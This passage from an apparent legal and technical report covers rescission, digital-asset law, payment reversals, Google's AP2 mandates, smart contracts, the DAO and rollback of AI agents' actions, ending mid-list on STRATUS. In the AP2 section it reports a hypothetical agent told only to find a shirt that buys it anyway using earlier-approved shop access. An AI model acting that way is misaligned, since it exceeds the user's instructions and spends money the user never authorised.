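Once the bakery owns the machine, the company may not be able to rescind at all, because third-party rights are a bar to rescission. But the bar exists to protect the bakery, which loses nothing if the dealer has to hand over the proceeds. It therefore makes more sense to stop the company from recovering the machine and still let it undo the contract against the dealer.

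### Does fraud leave A with a property right before rescission?

A claim to the proceeds is strongest if the dealer held the machine on trust, meaning that the dealer legally owned it but had to hold it for the packaging company's benefit. Judges and scholars disagree about whether such a trust exists and when it begins.

Robert Chambers argues that a trust for A begins as soon as A has a right to rescind. Lord Browne-Wilkinson similarly said in 1996 that a fraudster holds the property he obtains on trust for his victim. Lord Millett took the more usual view in *Lonrho v Al-Fayed*, where he held that an immediate trust was inconsistent with a contract that remains valid until someone sets it aside. Once A rescinds, however, courts may treat A as having kept an interest in the property throughout, at least as far as A needs one to trace it.

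Swadling rejects both trusts. He argues that until a court makes an order, A can only ask for one, just as a disappointed buyer of land can ask a court to enforce the sale. He also criticises Birke Häcker and Elise Bant, who think a victim of fraud has a power to withdraw consent to the transfer and so recover title. His best objection is that honest mistakes impair consent too, yet the common law lets people take back title by themselves only in cases of fraud and possibly duress, and only for goods they have sold.

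The disagreement can affect third parties. In *Latec Investments v Hotel Terrigal*, a lender with a mortgage over land improperly sold the land to its own subsidiary, which then gave a second, innocent lender a charge (a security interest) over it. If the original owner had been the beneficiary of a trust from the beginning, its earlier interest would normally have ranked ahead of the charge. The High Court of Australia held that the owner had only "an equity" to have the sale set aside, and the innocent lender won.

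Swadling's argument against the immediate trust is convincing. Under such a trust, a seller who had made an innocent misstatement would unknowingly become a trustee, and much of the difference between void and voidable contracts would disappear. A trust that begins on rescission and then applies retrospectively is also hard to justify in theory, but it prevents the dealer's other creditors from benefiting from its fraud. Lord Millett himself wondered whether courts should order the return only of land and other property with special value to the owner. On that approach, the packaging company would probably have to accept a money claim for an ordinary labelling machine, ranking alongside the dealer's other creditors.

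### Digital assets in the United States

Article 12 of the UCC has special rules for "controllable electronic records", which include bitcoin that a person controls directly. New York's version took effect in June 2026, and Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026) reports that more than 30 other jurisdictions have adopted the model amendments in some form.

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes a qualifying purchaser as someone who obtains control of the record for value, in good faith and without notice of a property claim to it. The Transactional Lawyer's *Chart Based Summary of UCC Art 12* (2022) explains that control involves being able to enjoy substantially all the record's benefit, having the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so and to transfer control, and being able to prove that one has these powers, for example with a cryptographic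 key. A lender that takes the record as security can also be a qualifying purchaser.

Under the New York State Senate's *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible* (2025), a qualifying purchaser takes a controllable electronic record free of any property claim. This protects buyers better than section 2-403, which requires the seller to have at least a voidable title. If an agent buys bitcoin in good faith and its principal obtains control, it should not matter whether the previous owner lost the coins through misrepresentation, a void contract or theft.

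Article 12's protection for a qualifying purchaser generally doesn't extend to other property that the record represents, except for certain rights to payment. Suppose someone tricks a gallery into selling a digital token that stands for a painting, then resells the token to a qualifying purchaser. The purchaser keeps the token, but needs some other rule, such as section 2-403, to keep the painting.

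### Digital assets in the United Kingdom

English law has traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as machines, and things in action, such as debts. Yang (2025) explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* that digital assets have long been difficult to fit into this scheme. Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), which came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025, an asset can be property even if it belongs to neither category.

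Hill Dickinson's *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025* points out that courts must still decide which digital assets qualify. The Act also has no rule about good-faith purchasers, and section 23 of the Sale of Goods Act does not help because it covers only physical goods. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View*, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, first proposed a statutory defence for innocent buyers of crypto tokens but later preferred to let the courts develop one, largely to avoid hard definitions.

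If A sells bitcoin to B under a voidable contract and B resells it to C, C can probably rely on an older principle of equity. Lord Westbury said in 1862 that a court would not interfere with a purchaser who had paid without notice of another person's right to set a transaction aside. C's position is uncertain mainly when the bitcoin was stolen or the first contract was void, because C then has to persuade a court to recognise a new defence.

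### What about people who only relied on the deal?

The bakery bought the machine, but rescinding a contract may also cause losses to people who never had an interest in the asset. If the packaging company rescinds its purchase of the sealing machine, a subcontractor may lose the job of installing it and an operator may lose overtime. Their losses do not prevent rescission. They can enforce any contracts they have with the packaging company, which may be able to recover the cost from the seller.

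Swadling describes an 1886 case, *Newbigging v Adam*, that divided the loss in this way. A man had joined a partnership because of an innocent misrepresentation. The court set the contract aside and ordered the defendants to repay what he had put in, with interest, and to indemnify him for the partnership debts he had become liable for. He could leave the partnership even though the firm had creditors, and the creditors kept their claims.

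A lender's protection depends on whether it has acquired an interest in the property. If a bank in good faith lends the dealer £10,000 secured on the labelling machine before the packaging company rescinds, the company can recover the machine only subject to the bank's interest. In practice, the company would have to ensure the £10,000 is repaid. The bank would have no such protection if it had made an unsecured loan because the dealer looked prosperous.

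Unsecured creditors can still block rescission in some cases. In *Oakes v Turquand* (1867), the House of Lords held that a defrauded shareholder could not rescind a share purchase after the company became insolvent, because rescission would prejudice the company's creditors. That rule does not extend to every sale. If B goes bankrupt, the trustee who takes over B's property generally has no better right to it than B had.

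*Society of Lloyd's v Leighs* (1997) bears more directly on AI agents. An investor in the Lloyd's insurance market had authorised certain companies to make settlements on his behalf, and later tried to rescind that authority for fraud. The Court of Appeal refused because rescission would have affected the people the companies had settled with. Suppose a software firm lies about its negotiating agent, and a customer uses the agent to settle 300 invoices before finding out. The customer may be able to recover its subscription fee, but it probably cannot use the firm's lie to reopen settlements with 300 innocent suppliers.

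### Who should bear the loss?

If the dealer has no money, either the packaging company or the bakery must bear the loss from the dealer's fraud. The bakery can argue that the company chose to deal with the dealer and could have checked its story about spare parts, while the bakery could not have known about their private conversation. Buyers also need to be able to rely on the title they receive, since an agent that trades hundreds of times an hour cannot investigate every previous owner. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025), from an Illinois provider of legal education, suggests that digital assets could not be commercially useful without such protection for buyers.

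The packaging company can answer that it lost its machine through a lie, and that the bakery was free to ask questions or demand a guarantee. Regular buyers can also spread the risk. Lord Upjohn observed in *Caldwell* that finance companies took account of bad titles when they set their charges, which a man selling his own Jaguar could not do. Automated resale strengthens the company's case, because a right to rescind is of little use if a resale can end it before any human has read the contract.

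In the same case, Lord Justice Sellers suggested that legislation to divide such losses might be overdue. If the packaging company has lost £22,000, the bakery might keep the machine but pay half of that sum. This is attractive for a single sale between two careful companies, but if agents have resold the machine 12 times in quick succession, a court would have to compare the care that each of them took. For standard goods, it is better to protect the bakery and delay paying the dealer. If the marketplace had held the £33,000 until noon, the bakery could have kept its machine and the packaging company could have claimed its £25,000 while the money was still there.

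## Can a completed payment or ledger entry be reversed?

Holding the dealer's £33,000 until noon would have helped the packaging company because the dealer would not yet have controlled the money. Once a payment has gone through, a right to have it back is much less useful without a power to take it back. Suppose the company pays £40,000 for the sealing machine by bank transfer and later rescinds the sale. The seller then owes it money, but the £40,000 stays in the seller's account until the seller returns it or a court enforces the debt. If the company pays by card instead, its bank might recover the money within weeks, without a judge deciding whether the description "new" was false. The seller could still sue for the price, as B2C2 sued after Quoine reversed its trades.

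Payment systems restrict reversals on purpose, so that a seller can ship goods knowing it has been paid. Finality is the point after which nobody can cancel a payment or transfer under the system's own rules. Clifford Chance's *Legal Considerations Around Smart Contracts* (2021) makes the same point about two programs that form and perform a contract at once, saying that their speed is useful only if the transfer remains valid when somebody challenges the contract behind it. Established financial markets generally have this protection, but it is less common elsewhere. A court can still order restitution after a payment is final by leaving that payment in place and ordering a second one in the other direction.

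### Who can reverse a payment?

The answer depends mostly on how the buyer paid. The table gives the main rules in Britain and the United States.

| Payment | Who can return the money | Main grounds | Time limit | Does an authorised agent's misreading qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback, both countries | Card issuer, under the network's rules | Fraud, non-delivery, goods not as described | Usually 120 days | Rarely |
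| UK credit card, section 75 | Card issuer, from its own money | Seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract | Usually six years | No |
| UK bank transfer | Payer's bank | Payment without the payer's consent | 13 months | No |
| US credit card, federal law | Card issuer | Charge without authority, goods not delivered as agreed | 60 days from the statement | Probably not |
| US debit card or personal bank transfer | Account holder's bank | Transfer without authority, bank error | 60 days from the statement | No |
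| US business wire | Recipient's bank, if it agrees | No authority, or payment made twice, to the wrong recipient or for too much | No right to cancel once the bank accepts the order | Only if the recipient was not owed the money |
| Bitcoin or ether | Whoever controls the receiving address | None | None | No |

A chargeback is a reversal under the rules of a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The buyer's card issuer claims the money back from the merchant's bank, which can contest the claim. The packaging company could seek a chargeback if it had paid by card, since a four-year-old machine does not match the description "new".

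Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also protects British consumers who buy something by credit card for more than £100 and no more than £30,000. It makes the card issuer liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The packaging company could not use section 75, because it is a company and the machine cost too much. US law also lets cardholders pursue the issuer over a complaint about a purchase, but only up to the amount they still owe on it, and with limits on how far from home they bought it.

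Bank transfers are harder to undo. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer generally cannot cancel an immediate payment once the bank has received the order. If the customer typed the wrong account number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it is not required to succeed.

For business wire transfers in the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lists the mistakes for which the recipient's bank may still agree to cancel a payment after accepting it. One is a duplicate payment, such as when a purchasing agent pays the same £40,000 invoice twice. An agent that pays £58,000 for a machine despite a £45,000 limit has not made a listed mistake if the contract binds its principal, because the seller was owed £58,000. Whether the bank may cancel that payment therefore depends on contract law.

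Nobody runs the Bitcoin or Ethereum ledger as a bank runs its accounts, so once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender needs the recipient's cooperation to get the coins back. An exchange can still correct balances in its own books, as Quoine did, and the companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them at a particular address. The victim of a theft or mistake recovers nothing from a freeze until someone also hands over the tokens or replaces them.

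### What if the agent misread its instructions?

The customer who asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and got 101 two-packs has a claim that fits none of these rules well. Suppose the order cost her $2,400 and she had given the agent her card details. The shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so the goods match their description, and nobody stole the card.

In the United States, the federal limit on a credit cardholder's liability applies when the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent with the customer's card details, and perhaps a history of successful orders, probably had apparent authority. The rule also covers goods the customer did not accept, so she may do slightly better by refusing the delivery than by signing for it.

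The debit-card rule mentions only actual authority, which seems better for her because she never authorised 101 two-packs. But under the official commentary, an account holder who lends her card to somebody who then overspends bears the whole loss, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transactions. She could object that the commentary concerns people and her agent is software, but this does not help her much, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the software is her tool, she made the transfer herself.

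Under British law, the first question is whether the customer consented to the payment. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* explains that customers usually consent by authenticating the transaction, for instance with a PIN or a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. A customer who approves the basket without reading it has authorised the payment. If the agent paid by itself, the customer's best argument may concern authentication rather than the mistaken purchase. If the rules required strong customer authentication (a check using two separate proofs of identity) and the bank did not apply it, the bank must generally refund the payment.

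The 2017 Regulations also give a payer eight weeks to ask for a refund of a payment made through the seller, such as a card payment, if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This could apply if a customer gave an agent a general instruction, such as to keep the dog fed. The bank would argue that the agent approved an exact total at the checkout, so a court would have to decide whether the authorisation was the customer's instruction or the agent's approval.

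Different rules apply to fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses, up to £85,000 a claim, when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer. The scheme does not cover payments that result from an agent's misreading alone. Coyle points out that it is also hard to apply when a fraudster deceives the agent, because it assumes that a human was deceived. A bank could therefore argue that it need not reimburse a customer whose software accepted a fake invoice, though it would be strange to refuse that customer while protecting one who believed the invoice personally.

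A British consumer may not need the payment rules. She can cancel most online purchases of goods from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether a person or an AI agent made the mistake. She must return the goods, and the shop can deduct any value they lost because she handled them more than she needed to. Cancelling restores both sides to their earlier positions without requiring a flaw in the contract. The right does not cover hotel bookings for particular dates or goods made to order, and it belongs only to consumers, so a company that buys a sealing machine cannot use it.

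### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer told the agent. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide proof of that. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a related shopping protocol, says the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

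When the customer is away from the screen, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent turns the customer's request into limits on what it may buy and pay. The customer sees them on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them. These are "open" mandates, because no particular basket exists yet.
2. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout with the contents and price.
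3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout's contents, which would no longer match if somebody changed the basket.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the customer's limits. They then issue signed receipts recording whether they accepted them.

The agent cannot present a second set of open mandates until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. This rule should prevent it from buying the same thing from several shops. If the customer is present, she signs the exact basket herself, so the agent needs no open mandates.

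In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the codes and checks that the mandates and receipts match. The records can then serve as evidence of what the customer and each company saw. The specification does not cover how to use them to resolve the dispute. According to an AP2 statement of principles, the aim is to provide evidence that helps payment networks "establish accountability and liability".

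In the dog food case, whether these records help the customer depends on the limits she signed. If she signed a limit of two boxes and the merchant accepted an order for 101, she can show that the merchant failed to make a required check. If she signed only a limit of $3,000 on dog food, the order passes every check and the records help the merchant. Her position is even weaker if the agent misread her request when it drew up the limits and she approved "101 two-packs" without looking. AP2 leaves the translation of her request into limits to the agent's developer, so her signature proves that she approved the translation, even if it was wrong.

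A signed instruction can strengthen a legal claim, and for a business it may decide the case, since a seller that has seen the spending limit can hardly rely on apparent authority. But AP2 does not oblige anyone to pay, so the refund has to come from another rule, whether in contract law, a statute or the card network's terms.

The records also help only if companies use them. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop that the user had approved weeks earlier. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. A shop that followed AP2 should have refused the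 order because it had no mandate.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards institute, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify the agents' authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

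### Who pays for agents' mistakes in late 2026?

Banks and card networks had made more progress on identifying agents than on paying for their errors. In September, Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks of AI agents and were working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Such a protocol can expose an impostor, but the agent that ordered the dog food would have passed its checks. The same month, PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reported that a group of global banks had warned about the safety of shopping through agents. Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026) found that payment companies were racing to shape this market while many shoppers hesitated to let agents spend their money.

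For now the customer usually bears the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November, compares an agent to somebody you have handed your credit card. If they buy the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised by you. The article's main source, Aaron Painter, runs an identity-verification company and so has a stake in the subject, but the American debit-card commentary supports his view.

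American Express has gone furthest in protecting customers from agents' errors. Its executive Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that an error by the agent, when neither the customer nor the merchant was at fault, was a problem that "has not been figured out". In April, the company announced that it would in future protect customers from charges caused by such errors.

The outline terms in American Express's *The next generation of commerce* apply to certain US credit cards. The agent must be registered with the company and must send it the purchase instruction that the customer authenticated. If the purchase differs from the instruction, the customer must first try to return it to the merchant, if possible. American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" hotel. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider currently offering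 this protection, although the outline terms described it as a future offering, with the full terms to follow.

Under this scheme, a signed instruction does lead to a refund when a purchase departs from it, because American Express has promised to pay. The refund is closer to insurance than to rescission, since the money need not come from the merchant, who has done nothing wrong.

Developers could also be required to pay. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That seems fair for the dog food, which any human would have got right, but it is less fair when a careful person could also have misread what the customer wrote.

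### An "equal and opposite" transaction

A blockchain is a ledger held in identical copies on many computers. Users can add entries but ordinarily cannot delete them. Blockchains often run smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically when certain conditions occur. Hamblen (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, compares such a contract to "a runaway train" in his speech *Smart Contracts*. He says that in most cases it will have performed the agreement before anyone raises a dispute, so courts will mainly deal with remedies afterwards.

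A self-executing contract changes who has to sue. Normally, a buyer who discovers the seller's lie before paying for a machine can refuse to pay and leave the seller to sue. Under a self-executing contract, the payment goes through anyway and the buyer has to sue, as Luesley observes in *Unravelling Smart Contracts*, a study of Canadian law.

In its *Smart contracts* project, the Law Commission concluded in November 2021 that English law could deal with these contracts without new legislation. It proposed in its advice to the government that if a court sets a contract aside after the ledger has recorded the transfers, the court could order an "equal and opposite" second transaction. Castle (2022), in *Smart Contracts*, explains that the alternative is to value the benefits and order payment in money, outside the blockchain.

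Suppose the packaging company's agent pays 20 ether for some digital tokens because the seller lied about them. The court would order the company to return the tokens and the seller to return the 20 ether. The ledger would then show the two original transfers and the two return transfers, and both parties would hold what they held before.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* raises several objections, the first being that rescission treats the original deal as though it had never happened, while the ledger continues to show it. Someone reading the ledger might conclude that the seller had owned the 20 ether between the deal and its rescission.

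If the contract was voidable, that reader would be right, because the seller did own the ether until the company rescinded. The record is misleading only if the contract was void, and even then it is no more misleading than a bank statement showing a payment and a refund. Salt returned his car even though it had been registered in his name. The more serious problem is that other programs may read the ledger and act on it without knowing about the court's judgment.

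Norton Rose Fulbright also warns about tax and about cross-default clauses, which put a borrower in default under one agreement because of something that happened under another. The tax problem may be manageable, since tax can follow the legal position. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court set aside a trust that a woman had created by mistake, which also removed the inheritance tax it had triggered. She did not have to change the historical record. A tax authority may still treat other transfers differently, and a program that has already paid the tax will not reclaim it.

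The effects of default clauses are harder to reverse. The company might also have a loan from an automated lending program that sells the company's collateral if the company's balance falls below 50 ether. The 20-ether payment reduces the balance from 65 to 45, and within a minute the program sells the collateral to a stranger. The second transaction brings the balance back to 65 but does not return the collateral. The stranger bought it in good faith, and the lender only enforced the loan's terms. The company would have to claim damages from the seller, if the seller was fraudulent or careless. With a paper loan, the company could have contacted the lender before the sale.

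The last objection, which seems the weakest, is that a contract may be stopped when only partly performed, and then has no exact opposite. If the program was to pay the seller 2 ether a month for ten months and the company stops it after four, the seller owes the company 8 ether. If the company has used some of what it received, a court can value that use, as it did with the moth-infested house.

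The main difficulty is stopping the program. Marino and Juels (2016), in *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts*, point out that rescission can end the legal agreement while the technology continues to carry it out. If the company won in court in month four, the program would still make it pay another 2 ether in month five. Castle advises parties to insist on code that somebody can halt, because a court order cannot take effect on a program unless its developers built in a way to stop it.

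A court also needs someone it can compel. If a seller refuses to sign a transfer of land, the English High Court can appoint another person to sign it. But nobody else can transfer a seller's ether without the seller's private key, the secret number that authorises transfers. Judges can imprison or fine a known seller who disobeys, but a seller known only by an account address can ignore them. An order to pay money instead also requires a defendant with assets that the court can reach.

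As Castle says, neither remedy literally unwinds the first transaction, but neither does rescission of an ordinary sale. Kruger had still spent months in the fruit shop, and the court made the parties pay for what they had received. A second transaction satisfies restitutio in integrum as long as the defendant can perform it and the first has not triggered other events.

### The DAO

Ethereum's users once overrode the result of a transfer. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, with no managers in the usual sense. In spring 2016, it sold tokens to investors for ether worth about $150 million. On 17 June, an attacker found that the program would pay out the same balance repeatedly before updating its records, and withdrew about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

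The program's rules locked the stolen ether in a separate account for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write new software. On 20 July, most of the network switched to this software, which moved roughly 12 million ether, including the stolen coins and what was left of the fund, to a refund program. Investors could claim 1 ether for every 100 tokens.

The new software left the old entries, including the theft, in the ledger and assigned the ether to a different account without the account holder's signature. Unlike a court-ordered second transaction, this did not require the attacker's cooperation.

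The investors got their ether back on the new ledger, but some users refused to switch to it because they thought a ledger that a majority could override was not worth having. They kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, and the attacker still had the 3.6 million coins there. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now had the same number of coins on both ledgers.

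The reversal worked partly because the lock had kept the ether from reaching good-faith purchasers. It also needed a loss large enough to persuade thousands of strangers to change their software. In 2017, a bug froze about 514,000 ether in wallets made by a company called Parity. Nobody had stolen the ether and no innocent buyer had acquired it, but the community did not adopt a proposal to release it. A company whose agent sends 20 ether to the wrong address could not expect the community to reverse the transfer.

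### Cancelling clearly erroneous trades

Stock exchanges cancel trades under rules that every trader accepts beforehand. Under the "clearly erroneous" rules, a US exchange can void a trade if its price, size or another term contains an obvious error, even if the other party didn't know of the mistake.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. As buyers withdrew, some automatic orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at, much like B2C2's fallback price. A few well-known shares traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 pm and 3 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period. US regulators later counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices that far off.

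For a share that had been trading at $40, this cancelled sales at $16 or less and left a sale at $17 in place. It could also turn a trader's profit into a loss. Suppose a trader bought at $15 and resold at $30 a minute later. The exchange cancelled the purchase but not the resale, so the trader had to buy a replacement share, perhaps at $40, and lost $10 instead of making $15.

The exchanges already had a general power to cancel trades before the crash, but they chose the 60% threshold afterwards. Traders complained that the process was opaque, and some had stopped trading during the crash partly because they could not tell which trades would be cancelled. New rules that September therefore fixed the thresholds in advance. If an error affected only a few stocks, the threshold was 10% for those priced at up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% above that. If it affected more than 20 stocks,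 the threshold was 30%. Traders normally had 30 minutes to ask for a review.

Exchanges later added price bands that block most such trades. In 2022 they restricted cancellation during normal hours mainly to cases where the bands did not apply or had failed. Blocking a trade is better than cancelling it because nobody has yet relied on the trade.

In Quoine, by contrast, the Singapore courts took more than two years to reach a final answer, and the judges still disagreed about whose knowledge mattered. A fixed threshold would have made Boonen's intentions irrelevant and drawn the line that Lord Mance's test left uncertain, somewhere between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin per ether. B2C2's software could have waited for the review period to end before it sold bitcoin elsewhere. Quoine, which already controlled the accounts, would also have had the right to cancel the trades, which it lacked.

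A short deadline can pass before anyone notices a problem. If Quoine had used the American 30-minute limit, Pulsar would have had until 12.22 am to complain about a trade at 11.52 pm, and Boonen did not notice anything until the morning. US exchanges can also act on their own initiative, usually before trading starts the next day, and that power would have been more useful to Pulsar.

A price threshold also catches only errors that show in the price. The packaging company paid a normal £40,000 for its sealing machine, and the lie concerned the worn motor inside the casing. If the technician finds the motor after three weeks, the company can still request a chargeback. If nobody opens the casing for five months, the usual 120-day limit will have passed, and the company will need the seller's agreement or a court.

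## Can software restore what an agent has changed?

A chargeback or a judgment can return the price of the sealing machine, but the packaging company's agent may also have added the machine to the asset register, booked an electrician to connect it and changed the maintenance calendar. If the company rescinds the purchase, it will have to undo those changes itself, probably with software, because no court will do it.

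Software can restore what an agent has changed in two main ways. Rollback returns a computer system to a recorded earlier state. If the company saved the asset register before the agent edited it, it can put the saved version back. A compensating action is a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The company can cancel the electrician's appointment and pay any cancellation charge, but it cannot restore the electrician's diary from a backup.

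Rollback resembles the strict common-law rule under which Clarke lost because he could not return exactly what he had bought. Compensating actions are closer to equity, where a court accepts that the first transaction happened and adjusts for it with money. But the court works out its allowance afterwards, from evidence of the actual loss, whereas a programmer usually chooses the compensating action in advance. Cancelling the appointment does nothing for an electrician who turned down another job, unless the programmer anticipated that loss and provided for it.

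Rollback works best on the company's own computers. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command-line program that keeps the old version of every file an AI model's commands change. The user can keep working with the new files and restore the old ones much later, as long as there is disk space. The design blocks commands that contact outside services unless the user allows them, because such commands are hard to undo.

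A partial rollback can cause new errors. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring an agent's state, lists consistency between local and remote state as a challenge. If the company restores its calendar to Monday's version but the electrician still has a booking made on Tuesday, the agent will find no appointment and may make a second one. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found more about storing and retrieving that information than about recovering from errors in it.

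### Sagas

Databases normally protect a group of changes by treating them as one transaction, so that either all take effect or none does. This works well for a transfer that takes a millisecond, but a transaction that lasts for hours can keep everyone else waiting for the records it is using.

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between these steps. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the completed steps.

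*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne as its example. AI agents make five bookings, each with a matching cancellation. The prices and fees below are made up.

| Step | Booking | Compensating action | Price | Cost of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | Cancel and pay the airline's fee | $900 | $150 |
| 2 | Berlin hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy | $700 | $0 |
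| 3 | Train to Cologne | Cancel under the railway's policy | $60 | $60 |
| 4 | Cologne hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy | $350 | $0 |
| 5 | Flight home | Cancel and pay the airline's fee | $900 | $150 |

Suppose the Cologne hotel is full, so step 4 fails. The system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin. It has nothing to cancel for steps 4 and 5.

The cancellations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. An agent that opens an account with a supplier and then orders through it has to cancel the order before it closes the account.

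The saga has worked as designed, but the customer in this example paid $1,660, gets $1,450 back, and has no trip to show for the missing $210. Another traveller may also have found the hotel full while the agent held the Berlin room and gone elsewhere, and cancelling the room does not bring that traveller back. Chang and Geng's system can limit the damage by replanning only the affected part of the trip, for example by finding another hotel in Cologne.

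Legally, these cancellations are not rescission. The airline did nothing wrong, and the customer is using a term of a valid contract that allows cancellation for a fee. If the airline had misdescribed the flight, the customer could rescind instead and would not owe the fee, because the term imposing it would disappear with the rest of the contract. A program that always cancels under the contract would therefore sometimes pay fees that its principal does not owe. If the principal knew about the false description, using the cancellation clause might also count as affirming the contract.

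### Can a better model avoid the fee?

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that software cannot restore what an agent has changed. If an agent books a ticket with a cancellation fee and the user no longer wants the trip, somebody has to pay the fee, however capable the model is. They present this as a formal result, although it follows almost immediately from their definition of a compensable action.

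The resulting practical advice is better than the proof. A company can reduce these costs by changing the agent's tools or the order of its steps. In the trip above, the agent would have saved $60 by booking the non-refundable train only after both hotels had confirmed.

They also consider a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task. Their program finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes the work from that point and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, using simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps.

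### SagaLLM

To cancel a booking, an agent needs to know the confirmation number, the cancellation deadline, and which other bookings depend on it. A language model can lose track of such details in a long task. Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, stores them outside the model, together with a log of each action and how to reverse it. Separate agents check each plan against the stored constraints.

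They tested it in March 2025 on four planning problems, alongside Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 working alone. In one problem, Pat collects two friends from Boston airport before a wedding and starts the 40-minute drive to the venue at 12.50 pm. At 1 pm an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat leaving for the airport just after 1 pm, although he had arrived there at 12.40.

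SagaLLM treats completed actions as fixed. The ten minutes Pat has already driven don't change, and only the remaining 30 minutes triple, to 90, so he arrives at 2.30. A court that orders rescission also has to accept that it can't change what has already happened, as it did with Kruger's months in the fruit shop.

The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng describe individual cases and give no success rates, and o1 found a workable plan for the wedding without SagaLLM. The tests involved making new schedules, and nobody cancelled a real booking. They support keeping an agent's records outside the model, but provide little evidence of how well compensating actions work.

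### What if the agent doesn't know whether its action succeeded?

Suppose the purchasing agent orders a sealing machine and the seller's system accepts, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only an error message. The company may get two machines if the agent orders again, or own one without knowing it if the agent gives up.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure with two small Llama models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription and making a wire transfer. Each trial had two runs, one normal and one with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they had completed the normal run, they coped with the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials.

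The usual remedy is to attach a code to each order so that the recipient's system recognises and ignores a repeat. This eliminated duplicates in the three tasks where the system supported them. In three others, a repeat did no harm anyway, for example because a database rejected the same change the second time. In the remaining six, the codes did not help, and agents usually duplicated the action.

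Both models are far weaker than those a company would probably use now, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap with newer commercial models. Buying a better agent therefore won't solve the problem by itself, because the company also depends on its suppliers' software. The law may not help either, because a company whose agent orders a second machine by mistake has still bought it if the seller had no reason to suspect the mistake.

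### STRATUS

Exact restoration is more realistic when one operator controls the whole system. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of AI agents that repair failures in cloud computing systems. Any repair might make things worse, so STRATUS handles each attempt as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. No other agent can change the system in the meantime.
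3. STRATUS calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines.
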